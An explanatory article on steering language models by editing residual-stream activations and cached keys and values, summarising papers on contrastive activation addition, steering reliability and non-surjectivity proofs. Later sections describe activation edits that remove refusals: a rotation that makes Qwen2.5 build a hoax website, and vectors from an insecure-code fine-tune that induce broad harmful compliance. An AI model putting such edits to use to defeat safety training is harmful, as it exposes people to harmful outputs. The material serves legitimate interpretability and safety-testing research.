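# Steering language models by editing their activations and cached attention states

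## How a transformer stores its state, and where it can be edited

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. People usually control it by writing instructions or by training it further, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Activation steering instead changes the numbers that the model computes as it runs. For each piece of text, at each stage of processing, the model computes a vector, or list of numbers, called an activation. Anyone with access to the running program can change some of these activations before the model uses them. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to the activations. They usually get it by comparing the model's activations on texts that show some behaviour with its activations on texts that do not. Cache steering applies the same idea to the intermediate results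 that the model stores for text it has already processed.

Research on these edits often raises two questions, both of which depend on details of the network. An edit can put a model into a state that no text would produce, and the first question is whether the model then behaves in a way that no text would cause. The second is why researchers have had more trouble editing the key vectors in the attention cache than the value vectors. The usual explanation involves how the model keeps track of word order.

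### From tokens to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their network had an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation. Most language models since then have kept only the decoder, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, so engineers call them decoder-only.

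The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector it learned in training. The embedding doesn't depend on context, so the token "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The decoder of 2017 had six; GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part (also called the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector that comes in. Each computes a new vector and adds it on, so that a token's vector $x$ changes within one layer like this:

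$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(x \text{ and earlier tokens}), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{FeedForward}(x')$$

Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Each token has its own, and at any layer it equals the token's embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of the word "bank". If "water", "mud" and "fish" appear nearby, attention moves the vector for "bank" towards the meaning "riverbank". Because the stream is a sum, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 becomes one more term in it, and every later layer receives that term as part of its input. The term stays there unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that clear out old information in this way.

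After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the results are all positive and add up to one. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the whole computation in one notation.

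### One attention head, with numbers

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight of them in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues. Each head has its own learned matrices, with which it computes three shorter vectors from every token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The head matches the current token's query against the keys, turns the matches into weights, and averages the values with those weights. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

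$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values of all tokens, stacked into tables, and *d* is the number of entries in one query or key. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of each query with each key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps these dot products from growing large just because the vectors have many entries.

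Suppose the text so far is "green tea is", and a head with *d* = 4 is processing "is". Its query is (2, 0, 1, 1), and it can attend to all three tokens, including "is" itself. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score (divided by √4) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| tea | (0, 3, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
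| is | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (10, 10) |

The weighted average of the values is (7.6, 3.3). Another learned matrix converts this to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream of "is".

Adding (0, 4) to the value of "green" leaves the weights unchanged and moves the output to (7.6, 6.0), a shift of 0.67 times the edit. If we instead add (2, 0, 0, 0) to the key of "tea", its score rises from 1 to 3, its weight rises from 0.24 to 0.71, the weight of "green" falls to 0.26, and the output becomes (2.9, 7.4). The effect of the key edit also depends on the first number of the query, which here is 2. For a later token whose query starts with 0, the same edit does nothing, and for one whose query starts with a negative number, it lowers the weight of "tea". The value edit always shifts the output in the same direction, and only the size of the shift varies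 with the query.

Keys also differ from values in the Llama and Mistral model families, where only the key encodes its token's position in the text.

### The causal mask and the KV cache

A head can use only the current token and the tokens before it. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this rule, the causal mask, by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of exactly zero. The mask is used in training because the model learns to predict every next token of a finished text, and without the mask its inputs would include the answer.

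The causal mask also prevents later text from changing the states of earlier tokens. When the model writes "hot" after "green tea is", the vectors of the first three tokens stay the same at every layer. Without the mask, "hot" would alter all three residual streams, and the model would have to recompute all their keys and values. The mask lets the program compute them once and store them in the KV cache, which holds a key and a value for every token so far, in every layer and head. The cache holds no queries, because each query is used only in its own token's step, as Krishnan and Schulz (2026) explain in *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches*.

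Using a model therefore has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and fills the cache. In decoding, it produces one token at a time. At each step it computes a query, key and value for the newest token, appends the key and value to the cache, and matches the query against all the cached keys. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of cache management, gives the cache's size in bytes as 2 × layers × key-value heads × entries per vector × tokens × bytes per number. A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and vectors of 128 entries. At two bytes per number, its cache takes 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens. Each token adds 640 keys and 640 values to the cache, and a researcher could edit any of them.

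The model has eight key-value heads, fewer than its query heads. Like many current models, it saves memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values, so editing one cached key changes the attention of every query head that shares it.

How long a cache entry lasts depends on the software. According to Li and colleagues, programs used to free the cache when a request ended, and many now keep it for reuse. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes how the serving program vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default, identifies each block by a code computed from the input, and reuses a stored block when a new request opens with the same text. When vLLM needs room, it discards the least recently used blocks. Because the code is computed from the input, editing a block in place would not change its code, and vLLM could reuse the edited block for another user's request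 that begins with the same text. Editing a private copy avoids this problem.

### Where an edit can go

| Place | What the edit changes | How long the edit itself lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | One token's running vector, and so everything that later layers compute from it | One step |
| Query | Which keys the current token matches in one head | One step |
| Attention score | The weight that the current token gives to chosen positions | One step |
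| Key | How strongly later tokens attend to a position | As long as the entry stays in the cache |
| Value | What later tokens receive from a position | As long as the entry stays in the cache |
| Whole cache entry | Which positions are there to attend to | As long as the added entry stays; a deletion is final |

The residual stream is the most common place to edit and the least selective. An edit there alters queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs all at once, as Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) observe in *Don't Lose Focus*. Researchers usually repeat the edit for every new token. Even an edit made at one step can affect later steps, because the keys and values the model computes from the edited stream stay in the cache.

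*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering can still affect a model's answers through the cache after the steering vector is removed. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "death" or "programming" to the middle layers of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model while it built the cache for a fixed first exchange. Then they removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document about how a model might detect an injection, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Without the document, the probabilities were 0.3% and 0.2%, so the injection noticeably affected the answer only under some prompts. Random noise of the same size barely changed the answer. Because the text of the first exchange was the same in every case, the injection could have reached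 the answer only through the cached keys and values.

A query edit is much narrower. If *r* is the vector added to the query and λ the steering strength (the number that multiplies it), then the score of each token *j* changes by

$$\lambda\,\frac{r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

and by nothing else, as Luo and colleagues derive. Softmax ignores any amount that is the same for all tokens: scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same weights as scores of 4, 3 and 2. A query edit therefore acts only through the differences between keys.

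*DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding the same vector to every key in a head leaves the head's attention weights unchanged. This follows from the same property, since every score moves by an equal amount. The paper therefore excludes keys as a target for edits. Adding the same vector to every value shifts the head's output by exactly that vector, because the weights sum to one. The derivation for keys leaves out positional encoding and covers only the case where every key gets the same addition. Editing a single cached key, like the one for "tea" above, does change the attention weights.

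*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) presents two ways to edit attention scores. The first adds a number to the scores of chosen tokens and must be repeated at each step. The second multiplies the tokens' cached keys by a factor, and this change persists. Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by about 2.7, whatever the query. But doubling a token's key doubles its score, so the token gains weight if its score is positive and loses weight if its score is negative.

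*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) describes the simplest form of cache steering. After prefill, one vector is added to the cached key and another to the cached value of a chosen token in each layer, and the model then generates as usual. The model never recomputes cached entries, so editing the token's value in layer 5 doesn't change its entries in layer 6, whereas editing its residual stream would have affected all later layers. Belitsky and colleagues conclude that cache edits do not compound, which is true for the edited token. Some accumulation is still possible in new tokens, because each one attends to an edited entry in every layer, and the attention output in one layer changes the token's query in the next.

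Whole entries can also be deleted or added. Deleting "tea" from the example would leave "green" with a weight of 0.88 and "is" with 0.12, the same ratio as before. Serving systems routinely discard entries to save memory. Adding an entry reduces the weights of all the others by the same proportion. The new entry doesn't have to correspond to a token. Belitsky and colleagues mention earlier work in which a separately trained network, a "coprocessor", augments the cache before generation starts.

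Other ways of controlling a model also affect its activations and cache. Prompting fills the cache, but only with keys and values that the unedited model computes from a sequence of tokens. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and therefore the states the model computes for every text. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) compares steering vectors with lighter variants of fine-tuning that update only a small subset of the parameters. A learned soft prompt is a series of trained vectors that the model receives in place of token embeddings and that need not match any real token. A learned prefix consists of trained keys and values placed in the cache at each layer, which likewise need not match any real token.

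## Adding a steering vector to the residual stream

Most steering research works by adding one vector to the residual stream, at one layer, while the model writes its answer. Computing the vector takes minutes and involves no training. Results vary a lot between behaviours, though. The method makes a model sound anxious or outgoing, but does a poor job of making it talk like Marie Curie.

### From one pair to hundreds

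Early researchers found steering vectors by gradient descent, which they had to run again for every new vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed them by subtraction instead. They ran the model once on "Love" and once on "Hate", recorded the activations entering a chosen layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. Then they multiplied the result by a steering strength and added it to the activations of a new prompt at the same layer. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unedited model continued with an insult, while the model with the love vector added continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

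With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of the completions from GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. The effect on toxic language was smaller. In the 6.7-billion-weight model OPT, steering cut the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, the lowest of any method Turner and colleagues tried on that model. However, the disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8. They also suspected that steering could bring out behaviour that no prompt can.

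A single pair gives a noisy vector, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), became the standard. Later papers often cite it as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), because the conference version gives the first author's name as Rimsky.

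### Building and applying the vector

CAA starts from contrastive pairs of texts. Panickssery and colleagues built them from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. One question about corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people change it) asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They append the letter of the "yes" answer to one copy of the question and the letter of the "no" answer to the other. The two texts are otherwise identical, so subtracting their activations removes most of what comes from the topic and wording. The letter for the target behaviour must vary between questions, or the vector would mainly encode the difference between "A" and "B".

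The researchers then run the model on both texts and record the residual stream at the answer letter. If $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the two activations for pair *i*, the steering vector is the average difference over all *N* pairs:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+}-a_i^{-}\right)$$

This equals the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones, hence the name "difference of means". Here is an invented example with three pairs and a residual stream of three numbers (Llama 2 7B has 4,096):

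| Pair | Activation with the behaviour | Activation without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 4, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (5, 0, 1) | (3, 1, 2) | (2, −1, −1) |

The average difference is (2, 0, 0). The first number rises by 2 in every pair, while the changes in the other two numbers cancel. Suppose the model is writing an answer and the current token's activation is (1, 2, 1). Adding the vector at strength 1 gives (3, 2, 1), and at strength 3 it gives (7, 2, 1). A strength of −1 gives (−1, 2, 1), which should suppress the behaviour.

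Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by testing every one with strengths of −1 and 1 and keeping the one with the largest effect. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model this was layer 13 of 32 or close to it, and in the 13-billion-weight model it was usually layer 14 or 15. Very early layers may not represent the behaviour yet. In the smaller model, the activations for refusing and complying answers were still mixed together at layer 9 and formed separate clusters at layer 10. Steering toward a simple topic may work at earlier layers. The wedding vector worked at GPT-2-XL's first layer and was most effective at layer 6 of 48.

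Steering requires choosing which token positions to read activations from and which to add the vector to. CAA reads activations at the answer letter and adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Turner and colleagues added theirs at the start of the prompt.

The sign and size of the strength then control the behaviour. With the sycophancy vector at strength 2, Llama 2 7B praised a user's proposal to eat only dessert, and at strength −2 it declined to recommend it. Panickssery and colleagues also combined steering with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The scores below are the average probabilities, over 50 test questions, that the 13-billion-weight model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, with the vector at strength 1.

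| Behaviour | Neither | System prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

For most of the seven behaviours tested, steering added to the effect of the prompt. The exception was sycophancy, where adding and subtracting the vector both lowered the score slightly, although steering did change how sycophantic the model's free-form answers were.

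### Fifty behaviours

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours, a much wider range. These included personality traits such as extraversion and neuroticism, misalignment behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, persona archetypes such as pirates and vegan advocates, public figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and formatting habits such as double spacing.

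For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They ran these 200 texts through Llama 3.1 8B, took the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 15, and tried steering strengths from 1 to 20. As a baseline, they put a plain instruction of the form "You are [persona]" before each question, both for the same model and for a stronger GPT-4 model. They tested each behaviour on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4.1 gave every answer three separate scores from 0 to 100, for the target trait (with separate scoring instructions for each trait), coherence and relevance to the question.

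| Group | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Formatting habits followed no clear pattern. Steering produced double spacing well, but it often did worse than a prompt at writing in capital letters.

The steered answers were much less relevant and coherent than the prompted ones. Average relevance was 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and average coherence was 49.3, against about 88. These averages cover all the trials, so we can't tell whether the personality trait answers were usable, even though they scored 90.8 for the trait. Poor coherence may also have inflated some trait scores. For example, steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting, but an incoherent model will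 probably make false statements anyway.

Bas and Novak explain the results in the table by distinguishing disposition from knowledge. A trait such as neuroticism changes how a model talks about any topic, and a fixed vector can push the model in that direction. Playing Marie Curie requires particular facts, such as the discovery of radium, and they argue that a "Marie Curie vector" can't make the model recall facts that aren't already active in the context.

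This fits the headline scores, but other evidence makes it less convincing. Llama 3.1 8B clearly has the knowledge, because it scored 89.1 on public figures when prompted. The problem must be in retrieving it, and vectors can sometimes help a model do that. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested vectors meant to make a model respond to a country's name with its capital. This worked in a 7-billion-weight Mistral model when they built the vector from at least 128 attention heads. However, the prompt names the country, so the vector only has to supply the operation. Recalling a whole biography may well be harder.

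Two of Bas and Novak's results also conflict. In their experiment on steering strength, persona archetypes and formatting habits reached the highest trait scores, at modest strengths, while personality traits peaked lower. In the comparison with prompting, personality traits scored 90.8 and archetypes only 67.1. The archetypes' low score may therefore come from a poor choice of strength rather than missing knowledge. Bas and Novak also steered only at layer 15, and they acknowledge that searching over layers might make some of the failed behaviours work. The failure to write in capital letters is also hard to explain by missing knowledge, since it takes no knowledge of the world. They suggest that strict formatting needs a kind of planning that steering disrupts.

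Another possible explanation is that a steering vector adds the same numbers to every token, while a prompt's influence can vary from token to token. A prompt that names Marie Curie leaves keys and values in the cache, and each new token can attend to them more or less strongly. Adding a constant vector suits a trait that should appear in every sentence, but not a role that involves mentioning radium in one sentence and Warsaw in the next. Bas and Novak's data can't distinguish this explanation from theirs.

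### When the differences cancel

Bas and Novak tested whether the distance between the positive and negative examples predicts how well a vector steers a behaviour, and found no relationship (a correlation of −0.045). In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found a better predictor, which is whether the differences between positive and negative examples point in the same direction across pairs.

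Suppose three pairs give the differences (4, 3), (4, −3) and (5, 0), each with a length of 5. Their average is about (4.3, 0), which is nearly as long and points roughly the same way as all three. If the last difference is reversed to (−5, 0), the average shrinks to (1, 0), a fifth of the length of each difference. Adding this average moves the first two inputs slightly in the right direction and the third in the wrong one. A higher strength makes up for the lost length but also pushes the third input further the wrong way.

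Braun found this kind of cancellation in a real model, applying CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. The experiments used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and goals, with 250 pairs for each vector and 500 test questions. The average difference between paired activations was about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that steered best, and more than four times as long for those that steered worst. If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) is one divided by this ratio. That gives about 0.5 for the best behaviours and less than 0.25 for the worst, so even the best vectors average over quite different directions.

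Steering made the target answer less likely on roughly a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

A developer can measure how closely the differences agree before using a vector, which helps to predict which behaviours will respond to steering. For most of Braun's behaviours, 150 pairs were enough to give a stable vector. Braun also built vectors from six other types of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Several of these gave differences that agreed much more closely, but on average the resulting vectors steered no better. Braun concludes that a constant addition is too simple for some behaviours and recommends methods that can apply different changes to different inputs.

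### Reading activations before the behaviour starts

CAA reads activations at the answer letter, when the text already shows the behaviour. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Steering Signals Come From* that reading them earlier, when the model is about to produce the behaviour, usually works better. For example, a vector for an emoji-heavy style could come from the last token of a prompt that asks for emojis, rather than from an average over the tokens of an answer already full of them.

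The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry, refusing requests and giving readable but nonsensical answers. A steered answer counted as a success only if another model judged that it showed the target and was still readable. The researchers searched for the best layers and strength for each source of activations. Vectors from the last token of the prompt succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over the answer alone.

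Averaging activations over both the prompt and the answer came close to the best result, at 42.6%, and on Qwen it did slightly better than using the last prompt token. Ye and colleagues think this is because the middle of an emoji-heavy answer is also the point just before the next emoji. They therefore tested 16 tasks in which the behaviour happens only once, such as answering "big" with its opposite, "small". On these tasks, activations from just before the answer steered far better in all three models.

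One weakness of that test is that the earlier activations came from a single token, while the later ones were averaged over the text. But in the main experiment, using the last token of the answer worked about as badly as averaging over the whole answer (21.6% against 19.8%), so the averaging probably isn't the main cause. Ye and colleagues also removed the part along the "about to act" direction from the vectors made from prompts and answers together, which cut those vectors' success rate by 8 to 22 percentage points.

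They then improved the vectors further with tail subtraction. To steer towards dogs, they write a prompt that asks for answers about dogs, gives examples, and ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". A second prompt contains only the last question and the unfinished sentence. Subtracting the second prompt's activation from the first's removes what comes from the question and the sentence, and leaves more of what comes from the request for dogs. With averaged vectors, switching from ordinary contrastive subtraction to tail subtraction raised the success rate from 60.1% to 86.3% on Gemma, from 58.4% to 72.5% on Qwen, and from 34.8% to 54.6% on Llama. These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, so a developer who had to fix the settings in advance would probably get lower success rates.

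Braun's results don't show the same advantage. Braun also recorded the activation just before the answer for some of the seven prompt types, and none of the seven clearly beat the others. But Braun used one layer and measured the shift between two answer tokens, whereas Ye and colleagues searched over layers and judged whole answers. Recording the activation before the answer may matter more for generating longer text than for choosing an answer letter.

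### Losing fluency at high strength

Panickssery and colleagues kept the steering strength low because higher strengths damaged the model's writing. In Bas and Novak's experiments, the trait score rose and then fell as the strength increased, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

Part of the reason may be a rescaling step in models such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Before each attention and feed-forward part, these models rescale the token's vector to a standard length. If that length is 1, the activation (1, 2, 1) from the earlier example becomes (0.41, 0.82, 0.41). Adding the steering vector at strength 3 changes the activation to (7, 2, 1), which rescales to (0.95, 0.27, 0.14). The second number is still 2 in the residual stream, but the next layer receives 0.27 instead of 0.82, about a third as much. If that number carried the topic of the user's question, the answer could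 easily drift off topic.

The simplest safeguard is a limit on incoherent output. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the strength that has the largest effect while leaving at most 10% of outputs incoherent. But this strength has to be found again for each model and layer. The typical length of an activation grows from layer to layer, so a strength that works well at one layer may be too weak at the next or too strong at the one before.

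Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, avoid this problem by rotating the activation instead of adding to it. They choose a plane that contains the direction of the behaviour, and turn the part of the activation in this plane to a chosen angle. The activation's length and the part outside the plane stay the same. If the plane in the example contains the first and third numbers, turning (1, 2, 1) fully towards the behaviour gives about (1.41, 2, 0), and the second number is still 0.82 after rescaling. The behaviour can't become arbitrarily strong, because the first number can't exceed 1.41.

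When Vu and Nguyen asked Qwen2.5 7B to create a hoax website, it refused with its activations rotated to an angle of 20 degrees and complied at 200. They tested the method on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and report little loss of general ability. To further protect coherence, they also offer a version that rotates only activations that already align with the target behaviour.

Rotation doesn't address every side effect. The effect of steering can also fade over many turns of conversation, and steering can draw attention away from important tokens in the prompt.

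### Different results for different inputs and models

The same vector also affects inputs differently because, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes, CAA ignores how much of the behaviour the model is already showing. Take two tokens whose first numbers are −3 and 3, and add the vector (2, 0, 0) to both. The results are −1 and 5, so one token still points away from the behaviour and the other may overshoot. One remedy is to remove whatever each token already has along the steering direction before adding the vector. Both tokens would then have a first number of 2.

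Results also vary between models. Da Silva and colleagues tested two methods related to CAA, though not CAA itself, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Both methods are meant to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word, without seeing any examples of it. Function vectors add up the average outputs of selected attention heads, and task vectors replace an activation with one recorded while the model was reading examples.

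The researchers compared each result with the model's accuracy when it had five examples in the prompt. Function vectors with their default settings reached 90% of that accuracy in 20% of the combinations of model and task. A search over strengths and numbers of heads raised the share to 52%. For task vectors, it was 35%. The researchers found no clear pattern linking the results to the models' designs, such as the number of layers or the type of attention. Tuning the settings for each model helps, but a good result on one model is weak evidence that the method will work on another.

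### Steering that spreads beyond its target

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that a steering vector can have a similar effect without changing the model's weights.

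Each of their contrastive pairs came from running two models on the same text. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and the copy on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the differences between the two models' activations. They added these vectors to the original model at layers 22 to 25 of 64, while it processed the prompt and for the first few tokens of its answer. Then they gave it harmful requests from the safety benchmarks StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI and counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent.

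The original model gave no harmful answers on StrongREJECT or HEx-PHI. On StrongREJECT, the fine-tuned copy gave them to 19.8% of requests and the steered model to 23.3%. The steered model also gave harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned copy on HEx-PHI, and the pattern held in all five other models tested. The gap was especially large in Llama 3.1 8B, which gave harmful answers to 0.6% of StrongREJECT requests after fine-tuning and 20.5% under steering. The steered models' harmful answers also contained less irrelevant code than those of the fine-tuned models, which made them easier to use.

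The effect was strongest at moderate strengths. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, the share of harmful answers was 0.3% at strength 1, 37.4% at strength 2.5 and zero at strength 5. It fell to zero because the model's text had become incoherent, not because the model had become safe again. Only 4 of 313 answers at that strength were coherent enough to count.

Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the bad examples clearly mattered, and the results don't show that every steering vector carries this risk. The benchmarks also measure something slightly different from emergent misalignment as researchers first described it. In the earlier work, models could still refuse directly harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. Cao and colleagues mostly measured a loss of refusals. That loss was broad, covering fraud, malware, disinformation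 and other topics far from the coding requests that had produced the vector.

Even steering vectors built for harmless purposes can weaken a model's safeguards. Cao and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which vectors for following a fixed output format, such as JSON, made it easier for attackers to get around safety training. They recommend that developers run safety tests with steering switched on, because testing the model without it would miss these effects.

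## Testing whether any prompt can reach a steered state

Turner and colleagues only suspected that steering can do things prompts cannot. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a related result: adding a steering vector to the residual stream almost certainly puts the model in an internal state that no prompt could produce in the unedited model. The proof covers only internal states, so a prompt might still produce the same behaviour through a different state.

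### Finitely many prompts in a continuous space

If we fix a model and a layer, every prompt gives one activation for its last token. This defines a function from prompts to vectors:

$$r:\ \mathcal{V}^{\le K}\to\mathbb{R}^{d}$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, *K* is the length of the longest text the model accepts, and *d* is the number of entries in an activation. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, and surjective if every possible output comes from some input. This function can't be surjective because there are finitely many prompts, while a single entry of an activation can take infinitely many values if we treat it as a real number. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the number of possible prompts has about 650,000 digits. The activations that prompts can reach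 are separate points with empty space around them. Mishra and colleagues ask whether steered activations ever land on one of these points.

Suppose activations had only one entry and the model accepted only three prompts, with activations 1, 2.5 and 4.2. Adding a steering vector of 0.6 gives 1.6, 3.1 and 4.8, none of which any prompt produces. A steered activation would match another prompt's activation only if the steering vector equaled a difference between two of the original numbers, which are ±1.5, ±1.7 and ±3.2. A number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of these six.

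The same reasoning works in a real model at the layer where the vector is added. The edit doesn't affect earlier layers, so for a given text the steered activation at that layer is the natural activation plus λ*v*, where *v* is the vector and λ is the steering strength. The list of differences is much longer, but still finite.

Real steering vectors aren't random, however. Researchers compute them from the same model's activations, so a vector could match one of the differences for a systematic reason. For example, adding Turner and colleagues' love vector at strength 1 to the activation for "Hate" gives exactly the activation for "Love", which is reachable with the prompt "Love". Ruling out such matches for vectors averaged over many prompts takes a more careful proof.

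### Why different prompts give different states

That proof builds on an earlier result about injectivity. Attention averages many vectors into one, and normalisation discards a vector's length, so one might expect some prompts to end in the same state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. They take two different prompts, *s* and *s′*, and treat the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the model's weights θ:

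$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^{2}$$

The prompts collide when *h* is zero. The proof relies on *h* being real-analytic, meaning it equals a power series around every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper, which a random point hits with probability zero. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one choice of weights for which the two prompts end in different states. If the prompts differ at some earlier token, the researchers set one attention head to attend almost entirely to that token and copy its value to the last position.

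Training starts from random weights, which almost surely avoid the collision set. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a finite number of gradient descent steps won't move the weights into it. A step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but, apart from exceptions of measure zero, it can't flatten a region with volume into one with no volume.

The result requires exact arithmetic and a real-analytic nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers, such as GELU or tanh. ReLU, which some older models such as OPT use, isn't real-analytic because it has a corner at zero.

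The researchers also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the final activations of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were the same. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

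Models that mark position only by rotating queries and keys, as the Llama and Qwen families do, are an exception. In such a model, a single token and the same token repeated ten times end in exactly the same state, unless a different token comes first. Every position starts with the same vector, so each head averages identical values and the attention weights make no difference. In practice, a start marker or a chat template usually comes first. The hand-built weights in the proof avoid the problem by adding a position vector to each token's embedding, as GPT-2 does. Mishra and colleagues use position vectors in the same way, so strictly speaking their proofs need a different construction for the three models they test.

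### Random, averaged and matched vectors

Mishra and colleagues replace *h* with the squared distance between a steered activation and the natural activation of some other prompt:

$$g(\theta,v)=\lVert r(s';\theta)-\tilde r(s;\theta,v)\rVert^{2}$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the activation of prompt *s* after steering with *v*. If *v* is zero, *g* is the same as *h*, which we already know isn't zero everywhere. So *g* isn't zero everywhere either, and random weights with a random vector give a match with probability zero. This holds for each of the finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any prompt matches is also zero.

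A difference-of-means vector is a function of the weights. The distance is still real-analytic, but the researchers can no longer set *v* to zero, so they have to construct weights for which the distance isn't zero. In one case they set everything except the position vectors to zero, so that an activation depends only on the length of the prompt. If the two prompts have lengths *i* and *k*, the steered activation can match only if every positive prompt in the contrast set has length *k* and every negative one has length *i*. The researchers exclude this by assuming that the prompts vary in length. The theorem also requires at least two prompts on each side, which excludes the "Love" minus "Hate" example.

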